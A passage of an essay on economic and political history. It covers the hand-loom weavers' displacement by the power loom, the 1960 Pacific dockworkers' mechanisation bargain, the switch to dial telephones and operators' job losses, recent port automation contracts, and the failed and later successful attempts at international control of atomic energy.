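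He concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the boom in hand weaving. That seems too strong, since several inventors were already working on the problem and his figures are equally consistent with its being invented later. But Ulster provides good evidence that low wages delayed adoption. Power looms could weave Irish linen with minor changes, yet manufacturers there still used hand looms in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose and power weaving spread.

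British hand-loom weavers' pay fell well before their jobs disappeared. Between 1820 and 1832, the share of cotton cloth made on power looms rose from a tenth to more than half, but the number of hand weavers fell by only about 5%. The market was growing, and a weaver could stay in work by accepting less for each piece. Most of the early damage was therefore lower pay, which employment figures did not show.

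### What the weavers asked for

The weavers usually asked for a legal minimum price for weaving. On 19 May 1808 George Rose, a minister, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill, saying he was doing so to oblige the weavers and had no great belief in it himself. Davies Giddy replied that high wages had already drawn too many people into the trade and that a minimum would draw in more. Spencer Perceval, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, expected employers to keep only the best workmen. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, blamed the wartime closure of foreign markets and doubted that many employers supported the bill. Hansard records that Rose withdrew his request the same day. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes evidence from 1808 that suggests the smaller manufacturers in at least one cotton town supported the bill.

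Peel was probably right about the cause, because power looms then wove at most about 1% of the cloth. Nobody in the debate mentioned them.

When the weavers petitioned again in 1809, Giddy compared their request to Robespierre's price controls. According to Hansard, Rose pointed out that magistrates already regulated the pay of silk weavers, so the idea had a precedent in Britain. But a committee rejected every proposal in 1811, in a report printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. The committee opposed limits on machinery because people could once have made the same case against the hand loom. It called grants of public money "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose", partly because they would raise expectations that no government could meet.

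In 1811, textile workers began breaking machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The movement started among stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, who mainly objected to low pay and shoddy goods, and spread to cloth finishers in Yorkshire. Most Luddites were not cotton weavers, but crowds in Lancashire did attack power-loom mills and burned one at Westhoughton in April 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, the government sent thousands of troops, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, some of them for murder. Britain had about six times as many power looms in 1820 as in 1813, so the attacks cannot have delayed their spread for long.

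By 1823 the hand weavers of Stockport were complaining about machinery directly and asking for compensation. The economist David Ricardo, then an MP, conceded that machinery could harm the working classes by reducing the demand for labour. According to Hansard, he still opposed any law against it because other countries would go on using machines and undersell Britain. This is a serious argument against a ban, but not against compensation. Ricardo advised the workers to show more prudence, by which he probably meant having smaller families.

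The weavers' prospects were public knowledge by 1827, when a report by the Select Committee on Emigration, reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described the change to power looms as being in "gradual but certain progress".

Pressure to help the weavers grew in the 1830s. Hansard records petitions from Bolton in 1834 signed by 10,000 people, by the magistrates and clergy, and by 45 manufacturers. The Commons appointed a committee under Maxwell, which recommended a minimum wage. John Fielden, who owned many power looms, proposed boards to settle rates. Such arrangements already existed on a small scale. *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* reprints testimony that masters and men in Paisley's trimming trade had a table of prices, and that one manufacturer liked it because it prevented disputes.

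In July 1835 the government asked the Commons to reject Maxwell's minimum-wage bill, and no such bill passed. Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, asked how a minimum wage could cure any of the causes of distress that the committee had listed, such as machinery, war taxes and exports of yarn to foreign weavers. The question was fair, because Maxwell himself had said that manufacturers brought in machines when wages rose, and Allen's cost model implies the same. A minimum price would probably have helped some weavers for a few years but ended the trade sooner.

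One of Maxwell's supporters suggested giving the weavers money. Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate West Indian slave owners, and he offered to second a motion for the same amount. Shared among the 188,000 cotton hand weavers of 1835, that would have been about £106 each, or more than seven years' pay at 5s 6d a week. Another speaker put the number of weavers in all trades at 800,000, which would have reduced the share to £25. The government did not adopt the idea. A royal commission advised weavers in 1841 to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

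Parliament passed two major social reforms in the 1830s. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week, and provided for four inspectors. It did not cover weavers working at home. The Poor Law of 1834 tried to end payments to able-bodied people outside the workhouse. Officials in the north applied it late and incompletely, so many weavers still received some help, but the reform weakened their protection when they badly needed it. Critics accused the Poor Law Commissioners of moving unemployed farm labourers into the manufacturing districts. According to Hansard's *Poor Law Commissioners*, one MP told the Commons that the commissioners should first have read the evidence on the hand-loom weavers.

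### Whether to slow the change

In the chapter *Habitation versus Improvement* of *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argues that governments often cannot choose the direction of economic change but may be able to choose its rate. His main example is enclosure, in which English landlords took over common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. The Crown opposed this from the 1490s to the 1640s. Polanyi considers slowing enclosure a success in itself, though later historians called the Crown's laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. People who lose their living can recover if new work appears about as fast as old work disappears.

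Polanyi's principle is sound, but he gives little evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure to a pace people could bear. He admits that the laws against enclosure do not seem to have seriously obstructed it. Landlords put their own servants on the juries, and could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. He also does not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the Crown's intervention. The growth of the cottage woollen industry might explain much of the recovery.

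It is also unclear that a slower power loom was what the weavers most needed. Suppose nobody had become a weaver after 1820, and that the 240,000 already in the trade had careers of forty years and were evenly spread in age. Retirement would have removed 6,000 a year, leaving 168,000 in 1832 and none in 1860. In fact there were 227,000 in 1832 and 10,000 in 1860. The trade took about as long to disappear as its workers took to grow old, but new people kept joining it during the 1820s. (The weavers of 1820 were probably younger than this example assumes, so some of the difference is due to later retirement.)

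Limiting entry to hand-weaving might therefore have helped as much as restricting power looms, but the people turned away would have needed other work. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had too many workers and that unions in other trades refused to admit weavers. A tax on power looms could have supported the price of hand-woven cloth for a while, but higher prices would have attracted still more weavers and reduced sales abroad.

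### Engels' pause

A more general objection to slowing mechanisation is that later generations of workers benefited from it. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gives that name to the period when wages lagged behind output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

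Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology increased the demand for machines and factories, while a growing population needed houses and streets. Businesses could not easily use more labour instead. In his model the elasticity of substitution was about 0.2 in 1810, meaning that if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms would raise capital per worker by only about 2%. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%, and profits grew from a fifth of national income to over two-fifths.

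Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep up with output. Population growth contributed to the pause in wage growth, because every additional worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen removes population growth from the model, the pause nearly disappears.

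Other economic historians dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Much of the disagreement over wages is about which price index to use. Allen finds a smaller pause when he runs his model with Clark's wages, though he is not a neutral judge. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argues that labour's share of national income changed little and that slow productivity growth held back wages. The stagnation of average wages is thus much less certain than the ruin of the hand weavers.

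If Allen is right, slowing industrialisation as a whole would have held down the wages of millions of workers to protect at most 240,000 weavers. Real wages grew by about 1.3% a year between 1840 and 1900, so delaying that growth by ten years would have left wages in any given year about 12% lower. Slowing the power loom alone would have reduced wages far less, since weaving was only one industry.

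The objection is much weaker against compensation. If the government had taxed profits from 1835 to pay each of the 188,000 cotton weavers an extra five shillings a week, it would have nearly doubled their income at a cost of about £2.4 million a year, less than 1% of national income. If capitalists saved a fifth of their profits, investment would have fallen by about £0.5 million out of roughly £34 million. The cost would also have shrunk as the weavers retired, if newcomers could not claim. Administering the payments would have been difficult but probably possible, since officials were then handling more than 40,000 claims from slave owners.

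### Which losses were avoidable

Some fall in the weavers' income was unavoidable. Their high pay depended on a shortage of weavers, which would have eased even without the power loom as more people learned the trade. In 1808 nobody could reasonably have predicted the power loom's effects. But much of their poverty after 1827 was avoidable, because by then Parliament knew that the change was coming and that the weavers were already poor, and it could have afforded to help. Unlike the dockers who later negotiated payments in return for accepting containers, the weavers had little bargaining power, because they worked in scattered cottages and competed for the same orders.

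The technology itself caused the loss of the craft. A government could perhaps have postponed it, but Ulster's weavers kept their looms only by working for very little. Compensation could have replaced a weaver's wages, but it would not have restored the value of his skill or the freedom to set his own hours, which factory work took away.

Child labour in the mills is the clearest avoidable harm of the four. Its dangers were well known by 1818, when seven Stockport mill owners and thirteen clergymen signed a petition for Peel's bill to regulate cotton factories, as Hansard records. An act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills, but it provided no inspectors and employers widely ignored it. Parliament did not provide inspectors until 1833. The industry still grew under the stricter law and had more than twice as many power looms in 1845 as in 1832. Poor families lost some of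 their children's wages, so the best policy would have combined the restrictions with income support.

It is harder to judge how many of the deaths in the towns were avoidable. The statistician William Farr calculated that a baby born around 1841 could expect to live about 45 years in rural Surrey but only about 25 in Manchester. Doctors in Manchester had been linking fever to dirt and overcrowding since the 1790s. Their theory that bad air caused disease was mistaken, but it was still a good reason to build drains. Allen says that towns were built "on the cheap" because capital was scarce, so better drains and housing would have competed with factories for money. This makes it unlikely that all the excess deaths were avoidable at an acceptable cost. But many of them probably were, because Parliament did not pass its first general Public Health Act until 1848, and even then left most towns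 free to do nothing.

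## Containers on the docks and dial telephones

Unlike the hand-loom weavers who faced the power loom, dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States could make others pay them to accept new machinery and methods, and in 1960 they agreed to do so for $29 million. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced many of their operators with dial equipment without a comparable bargain. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of what a settlement is worth, although the workers differed in age, sex and how long they expected to stay in the job.

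### The bargain of 1960

Longshoremen, or dockworkers, used to carry sacks, crates and barrels on and off ships piece by piece, and a ship could spend a week or more in port. In 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers by ship from Newark to Houston. A crane could lift each container whole, so nobody had to touch the goods inside until they reached the customer. The Matson line was carrying containers between California and Hawaii by 1958, so longshoremen and employers on the Pacific coast had seen containers in use before they negotiated over them.

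The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, had rules and customs that protected jobs. Longshoremen had to take some cargo that arrived on pallets off them and then put it back on. Under a custom called "four-on, four-off", half the men in a ship's hold rested while the other half worked. Bridges thought the union would eventually lose these rules and should sell them while they were still worth something.

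The Pacific Maritime Association represented the employers, and its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave them the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and hire only the men they needed. It also ended the repeated handling of cargo. The minimum gang for loose cargo became eight men and sometimes a boss, with four more if they loaded by hand, so mechanical loading could cut a gang by a third. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method required, the employer's number applied until the grievance procedure settled the matter. The union kept its safety rules and a ban on "speed-up", defined as an onerous workload for an individual worker.

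In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement, which the two sides could jointly make compulsory. It also guaranteed workers pay for a minimum number of hours each week, but only if new methods, rather than slow trade, had reduced the available work. The agreement contained no separate ban on layoffs. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly their whole daily contribution.

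The employers got this cheaply. At the basic wage of about $2.80 an hour, $5 million would have paid for about 1.8 million hours of work, or fewer than 900 full-time jobs. The agreement also capped their liability by cutting all guarantees and benefits in proportion if the money ran short.

Only men who were already fully registered could claim from the fund. According to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an encyclopaedia article, these "A men" also had first choice of work. Partly registered "B men" took what was left and received ordinary welfare and holiday benefits, but nothing from the agreement. Casual workers, whom employers hired when both lists ran out, and anyone who joined later also got nothing from the fund.

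### Why the bargain weakened by 1971

Output per hour on the Pacific docks rose by roughly 40% in the first five years, by later estimates. Most of this gain seems to have come from the end of the old rules, since containers still carried little of the cargo. Employment held up because trade was growing quickly. An opinion piece in Air Freight News (2023) credits both the union's cooperation and Asian trade for the growth of the West Coast ports. Cooperation probably helped, but ships from Asia would have used Pacific ports in any case, and the Vietnam War brought more cargo.

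The employers therefore never had to pay the weekly guarantee. If tonnage had stayed flat, the same rise in productivity would have cut hours by almost 30%. Even for a workforce of 10,000, smaller than the real one, that equals nearly 3,000 full-time jobs, more than three times as many as the whole fund could have paid for. So the agreement's success is weak evidence that its guarantee would have worked in a slump.

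In 1966 the two sides signed a second agreement, which put more money into retirement but dropped the guarantee. They divided the unspent money among the fully registered men. The agreement also let employers keep skilled crane drivers as permanent staff instead of taking them in turn from the union's hiring hall, which had shared out the work. Containers then spread quickly, and the union had given up the guarantee just before its members were likely to need it. Workers in inland warehouses, many of them in other unions or none, began packing and unpacking the containers.

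The union's demands before the 1971 strike show what its members thought they had lost. They wanted a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang sizes, more control over container work, and an allowance for men who had to move because their port was in trouble. Talks made little progress on the guarantee of work or pay or on container work. The strike lasted more than 130 days in all, with an interruption by court order. The 1972 settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18.

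The employers had bought a permanent right with temporary payments. In a letter about automation at a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as the start of a tradition of modernisation.

### What happened to the telephone operators

Before dial service, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Each new subscriber gave all the others one more person to call, so the operators' work grew faster than the number of telephones. With dial service, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, adopted dial service mainly to control the cost of a growing network.

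Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Comparing how women's employment changed in each town should cancel out anything that affected both, such as a national boom. Feigenbaum and Gross make this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before 1940. They leave out larger cities, which converted one exchange at a time.

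The method assumes that the two groups of cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjust for population. They also find that women's employment followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, which makes the assumption fairly believable.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city switched to dial. To find out what happened to the women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Many of the operators had married and changed their names, so the tracing relied on family trees that genealogists had put online.

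Ten years later, women whose city had switched were eight percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. Operators over 25 did worst and were about seven points less likely to have any job, which accounts for more than half of the displacement in that age group. Across all ages, women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of comparable operators elsewhere. This figure uses the typical pay for each occupation, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

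These averages look small partly because turnover was as high as 40% a year, so most operators would have left within ten years anyway. A census taken once a decade also misses a woman who spent two years looking for work between counts. A government survey from the early 1930s, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed up 78 displaced operators after a year. The telephone company had taken back 18, other employers had hired 33, and the remaining 27 had neither kind of job. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

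Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7% of women aged 16 to 25, but the estimated change in the group's overall employment rate was almost exactly zero. A fall of 0.7 points is unlikely, though the margin of error does not quite exclude it. Growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for nearly nine-tenths of the lost jobs. The youngest women more often went into restaurants, which paid less.

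Feigenbaum and Gross try to explain the new jobs mostly by ruling out other causes. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and telephone companies usually raised their prices after a switch, so savings on calls cannot explain the new jobs. The young women also did not push other groups out of these occupations. Wages did not clearly fall, although a change of up to 10% in either direction could have gone undetected. They conclude that employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, doctors hired stenographers to write up patients' notes.

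This recovery depended on a healthy economy. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in cities where the early Great Depression was most severe. It also seems to have recovered less well in manufacturing towns, where employers mostly wanted men.

### Why the dockers could bargain and the operators could not

The dockers could stop much of the country's trade by refusing to work at a few places. Their employers negotiated as one association, and the agreement covered the whole coast from Bellingham, near the Canadian border, to San Diego, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. No employer could undercut the others by refusing to pay into the fund. The savings were large enough to share, and the change was visible early and came slowly enough to negotiate over.

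Most of this was also true of the telephone operators. They mainly worked for one company, and a city needed two or three years to prepare for dial service. The change was gradual across the country. AT&T had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of them by 1978. But each exchange switched over in only a few minutes. It is less clear how much AT&T could have shared with the operators, because dial service mainly kept its costs from rising.

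Operators could once stop the service too. In 1919 they shut down most of New England's telephones for six days and won a raise. But company unions replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s, before most cities switched to dial. The comparison suggests that organised power made the difference, but high turnover probably mattered as well, since a woman who expected to leave in two years had little reason to strike for a pension.

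### Port contracts since 2024

Dockworkers still have this power. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association, the union on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days at ports that handle more than half of the country's container traffic, according to CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike*. Its members then approved a six-year contract that raises top pay by 62%, to $63 an hour (Fortune, 2025).

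The *Master Contract* between the union and USMX, the employers' alliance, bans fully automated terminals until September 2030. It defines these as "devoid of human interaction", so it still allows a good deal of automation. An employer has to give notice before it buys new technology and then negotiate with the union over staffing for up to 120 days. Any remaining disagreement goes to a joint committee and then, if necessary, to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. If every step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts about seven months plus the hearing, so the union gets a delay and a say over staffing, but no veto.

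The contract also requires at least one operator for each new yard crane while the terminal is serving both trucks and a ship. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the union wanted to prevent arrangements like the one at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where cranes do part of their work alone and employers can assign several of them to one worker watching by video. The contract does not change staffing for cranes already in use.

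Employers argue that modern equipment creates work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume with new cranes while hours worked rose by the same proportion. If so, each container took about as much labour as before and the cranes saved land, so the example doesn't show what happens when a machine saves labour.

The two sides also disagree about Los Angeles and Long Beach, which have the country's only fully automated terminals. The Journal of Commerce reported that a union video blamed automation there for the loss of some 600 jobs. The shipping company Maersk responded with figures showing that the number of local dockworkers paid for at least an hour's work had grown. That number could rise even if total hours fell, so it does not settle the dispute.

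Washington State has used legislation instead of bargaining. Chirls's *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation* describes a law signed in March 2026 that permanently bars the state's ports from spending public money on automated container equipment. The law covers remotely operated machines even if a person can intervene, but private companies can still buy the equipment.

Such restrictions may cost fairly little for now. CBS News cites a Spanish research centre that in 2023 found no clear evidence that automated terminals outperform conventional ones. Ports are also partly sheltered from competition, because cargo bound for New Jersey cannot cheaply go through Rotterdam. If automated ports become much better, the restrictions will cost more.

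### Whether office workers could do the same

Clerical workers on the docks have already made such a bargain. In 2002 the Pacific employers won the right to use new information technology, which would eliminate 400 or more clerks' positions. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reported that the clerks would retrain for other work and that every unionised dockworker was guaranteed a job until retirement. Some people compared the deal to the 1960 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the East Coast contract goes further and bars AI from clerical functions altogether.

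But these clerks belong to a union that can close a port. About 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach belong to it too, and make up only 2% of its workforce there. They reached a tentative deal in 2026 just before a strike deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026) reported that thousands of dockworkers were expected to honour the watchmen's picket line if they struck.

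Most office workers have no such allies. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A strike by insurance claims processors would cause delays that grow over weeks, giving their employer time to send the work elsewhere or automate it sooner. Office workers might gain more influence by joining a union with workers who are harder to replace, as hospital billing clerks could with nurses.

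Office employers are also numerous and compete with each other. If one insurer paid into a fund for displaced staff and its rivals didn't, it would have higher costs. An agreement across the industry would solve this, but American employers rarely negotiate that way. Film and television are an exception. The major studios bargain jointly with Hollywood's writers, who won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Video-game performers won rules on digital copies of themselves in 2025.

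The savings from AI may well be large enough to compensate office workers. But competition could force employers to pass much of the savings on to customers, or the companies that sell the AI could keep them, and a claims handlers' union doesn't bargain with either group. A government can tax that money and could use it to pay displaced workers, whether or not they have a union.

The change will also be harder to see than a crane or a dial telephone. An employer can introduce AI through a software update and reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave. Under a guarantee like the one in 1960, somebody would have to decide whether a clerk lost her hours to the software or to a fall in business. A requirement to give notice before buying technology, like the one in the East Coast contract, would help, and an employer could follow it even if its staff had no power to strike.

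### Losses prevented and losses moved

The dock settlement protected registered men from much of the loss that older telephone operators suffered. They could retire early with a payout, and the rest kept working while the workforce shrank mainly through retirement. But they had to work in smaller crews, and containers made their skill at stowing loose cargo nearly worthless. The settlement also did little for ports such as San Francisco, whose container trade moved across the bay to Oakland.

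Some of the burden moved to people outside the agreement. Young men who might have become dockers found fewer openings, but the telephone study suggests that this may have done them little harm, because newcomers can usually find other work when the economy is strong. That is a reason to spend limited money on existing workers, but these should have included B men and casuals who had worked on the docks for years and had as much to lose as some of the men the fund protected.

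The telephone companies knew two or three years in advance that the switch to dial was coming, and could have used that time to prevent much of the operators' loss at a modest cost. Suppose an exchange had 100 operators and needed only 20 after the switch. If 40% left each year and the company filled their places with temporary staff, only about 22 of the original operators would remain after three years. Career operators left less often than that, so more would probably have stayed, but the company could have offered them the remaining jobs first and paid the others to retire or retrain.

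## International control of atomic energy after 1945

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide. Governments were acting unusually early, before any country had atomic power stations to give up, and Hiroshima had already shown what the technology could do, so the Collingridge dilemma barely applied. The plan still failed within months. A weaker system of promises and inspections followed in 1957 and 1968, and it has worked better than many people expected. Proposals for an international AI agency borrow from both attempts.

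### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt in 1944 and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

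International control of atomic energy became a respectable idea after Hiroshima. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how control might work. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in seven weeks.

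Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to look for violations. Atomic power and atomic bombs need the same raw material and many of the same plants, so a country could run its plants honestly for years and still be close to having a bomb. Its neighbours would know this, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret work of their own.

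The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. A single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium would need about 300 of them, and they would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as instruments. The work would be too dreary to attract people able to do it well. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle new to them.

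The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than individual countries, should own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make explosives. Countries could still operate safer reactors with fuel from the Authority. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant owned by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

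The plan relied on uranium being the only common natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy might soon come from clay or iron. They thought that fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, would be impossible on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium still covered hydrogen bombs only because they need an ordinary atomic bomb to set them off. Barnard and colleagues also wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" its fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons.

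The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Its section on the transition argues that the American monopoly would disappear anyway and that international control would only speed this up. That was correct, but it was little comfort to Soviet leaders, who would have to accept control while the monopoly lasted.

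### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005), and then presented the plan with several changes.

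Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, under licence and inspection. He wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones. He also demanded swift punishment for any country that broke the agreement, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council.

The survey was probably the most damaging change. It would have shown American officials what the Soviet Union had before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

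Most of the public argument was about the veto, which hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, other countries would have to decide whether to threaten war, whatever the voting rule. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all made similar objections. But by then Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to back down.

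The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. A committee would then oversee compliance, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before it could know whether anyone else was building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Soviet leaders made the offer as propaganda and did not expect anyone to accept it.

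Soviet diplomats also said the proposed authority would be a trust dominated by the United States, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. They had reason to worry, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations.

By December, even some of America's allies, including Britain and Canada, had made clear that they disliked the Baruch Plan's inflexibility, Time's *Atomic Age* reported. Baruch got his vote on 30 December. A newspaper story from that day, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, gives the result as ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the plan went no further. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, traces another three years of fruitless talks, which ended in November 1949, after the Soviet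 Union had tested its first bomb in August.

### Whether the plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Better diplomacy would not have removed these causes.

One cause was that any agreement had to come into force in stages, and because only one side had bombs, each stage would have left one side or the other exposed. Another was a conflict between openness and security. The United States needed enough access to be sure there was no secret Soviet programme, but the same access would have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

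Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. American forces in Europe were shrinking, and the bomb seemed a cheap way to make up for the reduction. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor uranium, and American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. By August 1945, Stalin had fully committed himself to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. That is only one man's recollection, but the Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also suggest that Stalin doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable.

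Better foresight might have made things worse. Several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that accurate intelligence about Soviet progress could have made such an attack more likely. At the end of 1947, however, the United States had only 13 bombs and knew little about where to drop them.

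The plan might have worked if circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, or if the two countries had been about equally strong, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. Their account of the full plan is still convincing. People clearly foresaw the arms race, but in 1946 no government had a workable way to prevent it.

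The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in 1959, and it is hard to believe that deterrence required the last 9,000. They agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal and satellites could count launchers without on-site inspections.

### The bargain of 1957 and 1968

President Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It owns no mines or enrichment plants. The agency relies on the inspection methods that the consultants of 1946 had rejected, as the Y-12 National Security Complex points out in its history of the period.

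The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made these inspections compulsory for most countries. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a weapon before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear power and receive help with it, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

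The Non-Proliferation Treaty is plainly unequal, yet nearly every country has joined it, probably because most governments worried less about the American arsenal than about their neighbours. By joining, a government gave up a bomb that would have been expensive and gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building one. The Baruch Plan could not offer Stalin similar assurance, because the country he feared already had the bomb.

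The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. They were still enemies, but neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to have nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require either of them to give up any of its own.

### How the inspections work

The procedure resembles an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and the operators keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors then visit and count fuel rods, weigh containers and measure radiation to confirm what is inside. They seal stored material and install cameras to monitor it between visits.

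The agency tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year if it is ordinary reactor fuel, which needs much more work. Inspectors cannot stop a diversion, so detecting one only gives other governments time to react.

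Even honest accounts are never exact. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounts at a plant of this size therefore cannot rule out a theft, and the agency has to depend on cameras and seals.

The worst failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre during the 1980s and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors had no practical way to check those buildings, and they learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Most members have since accepted it.

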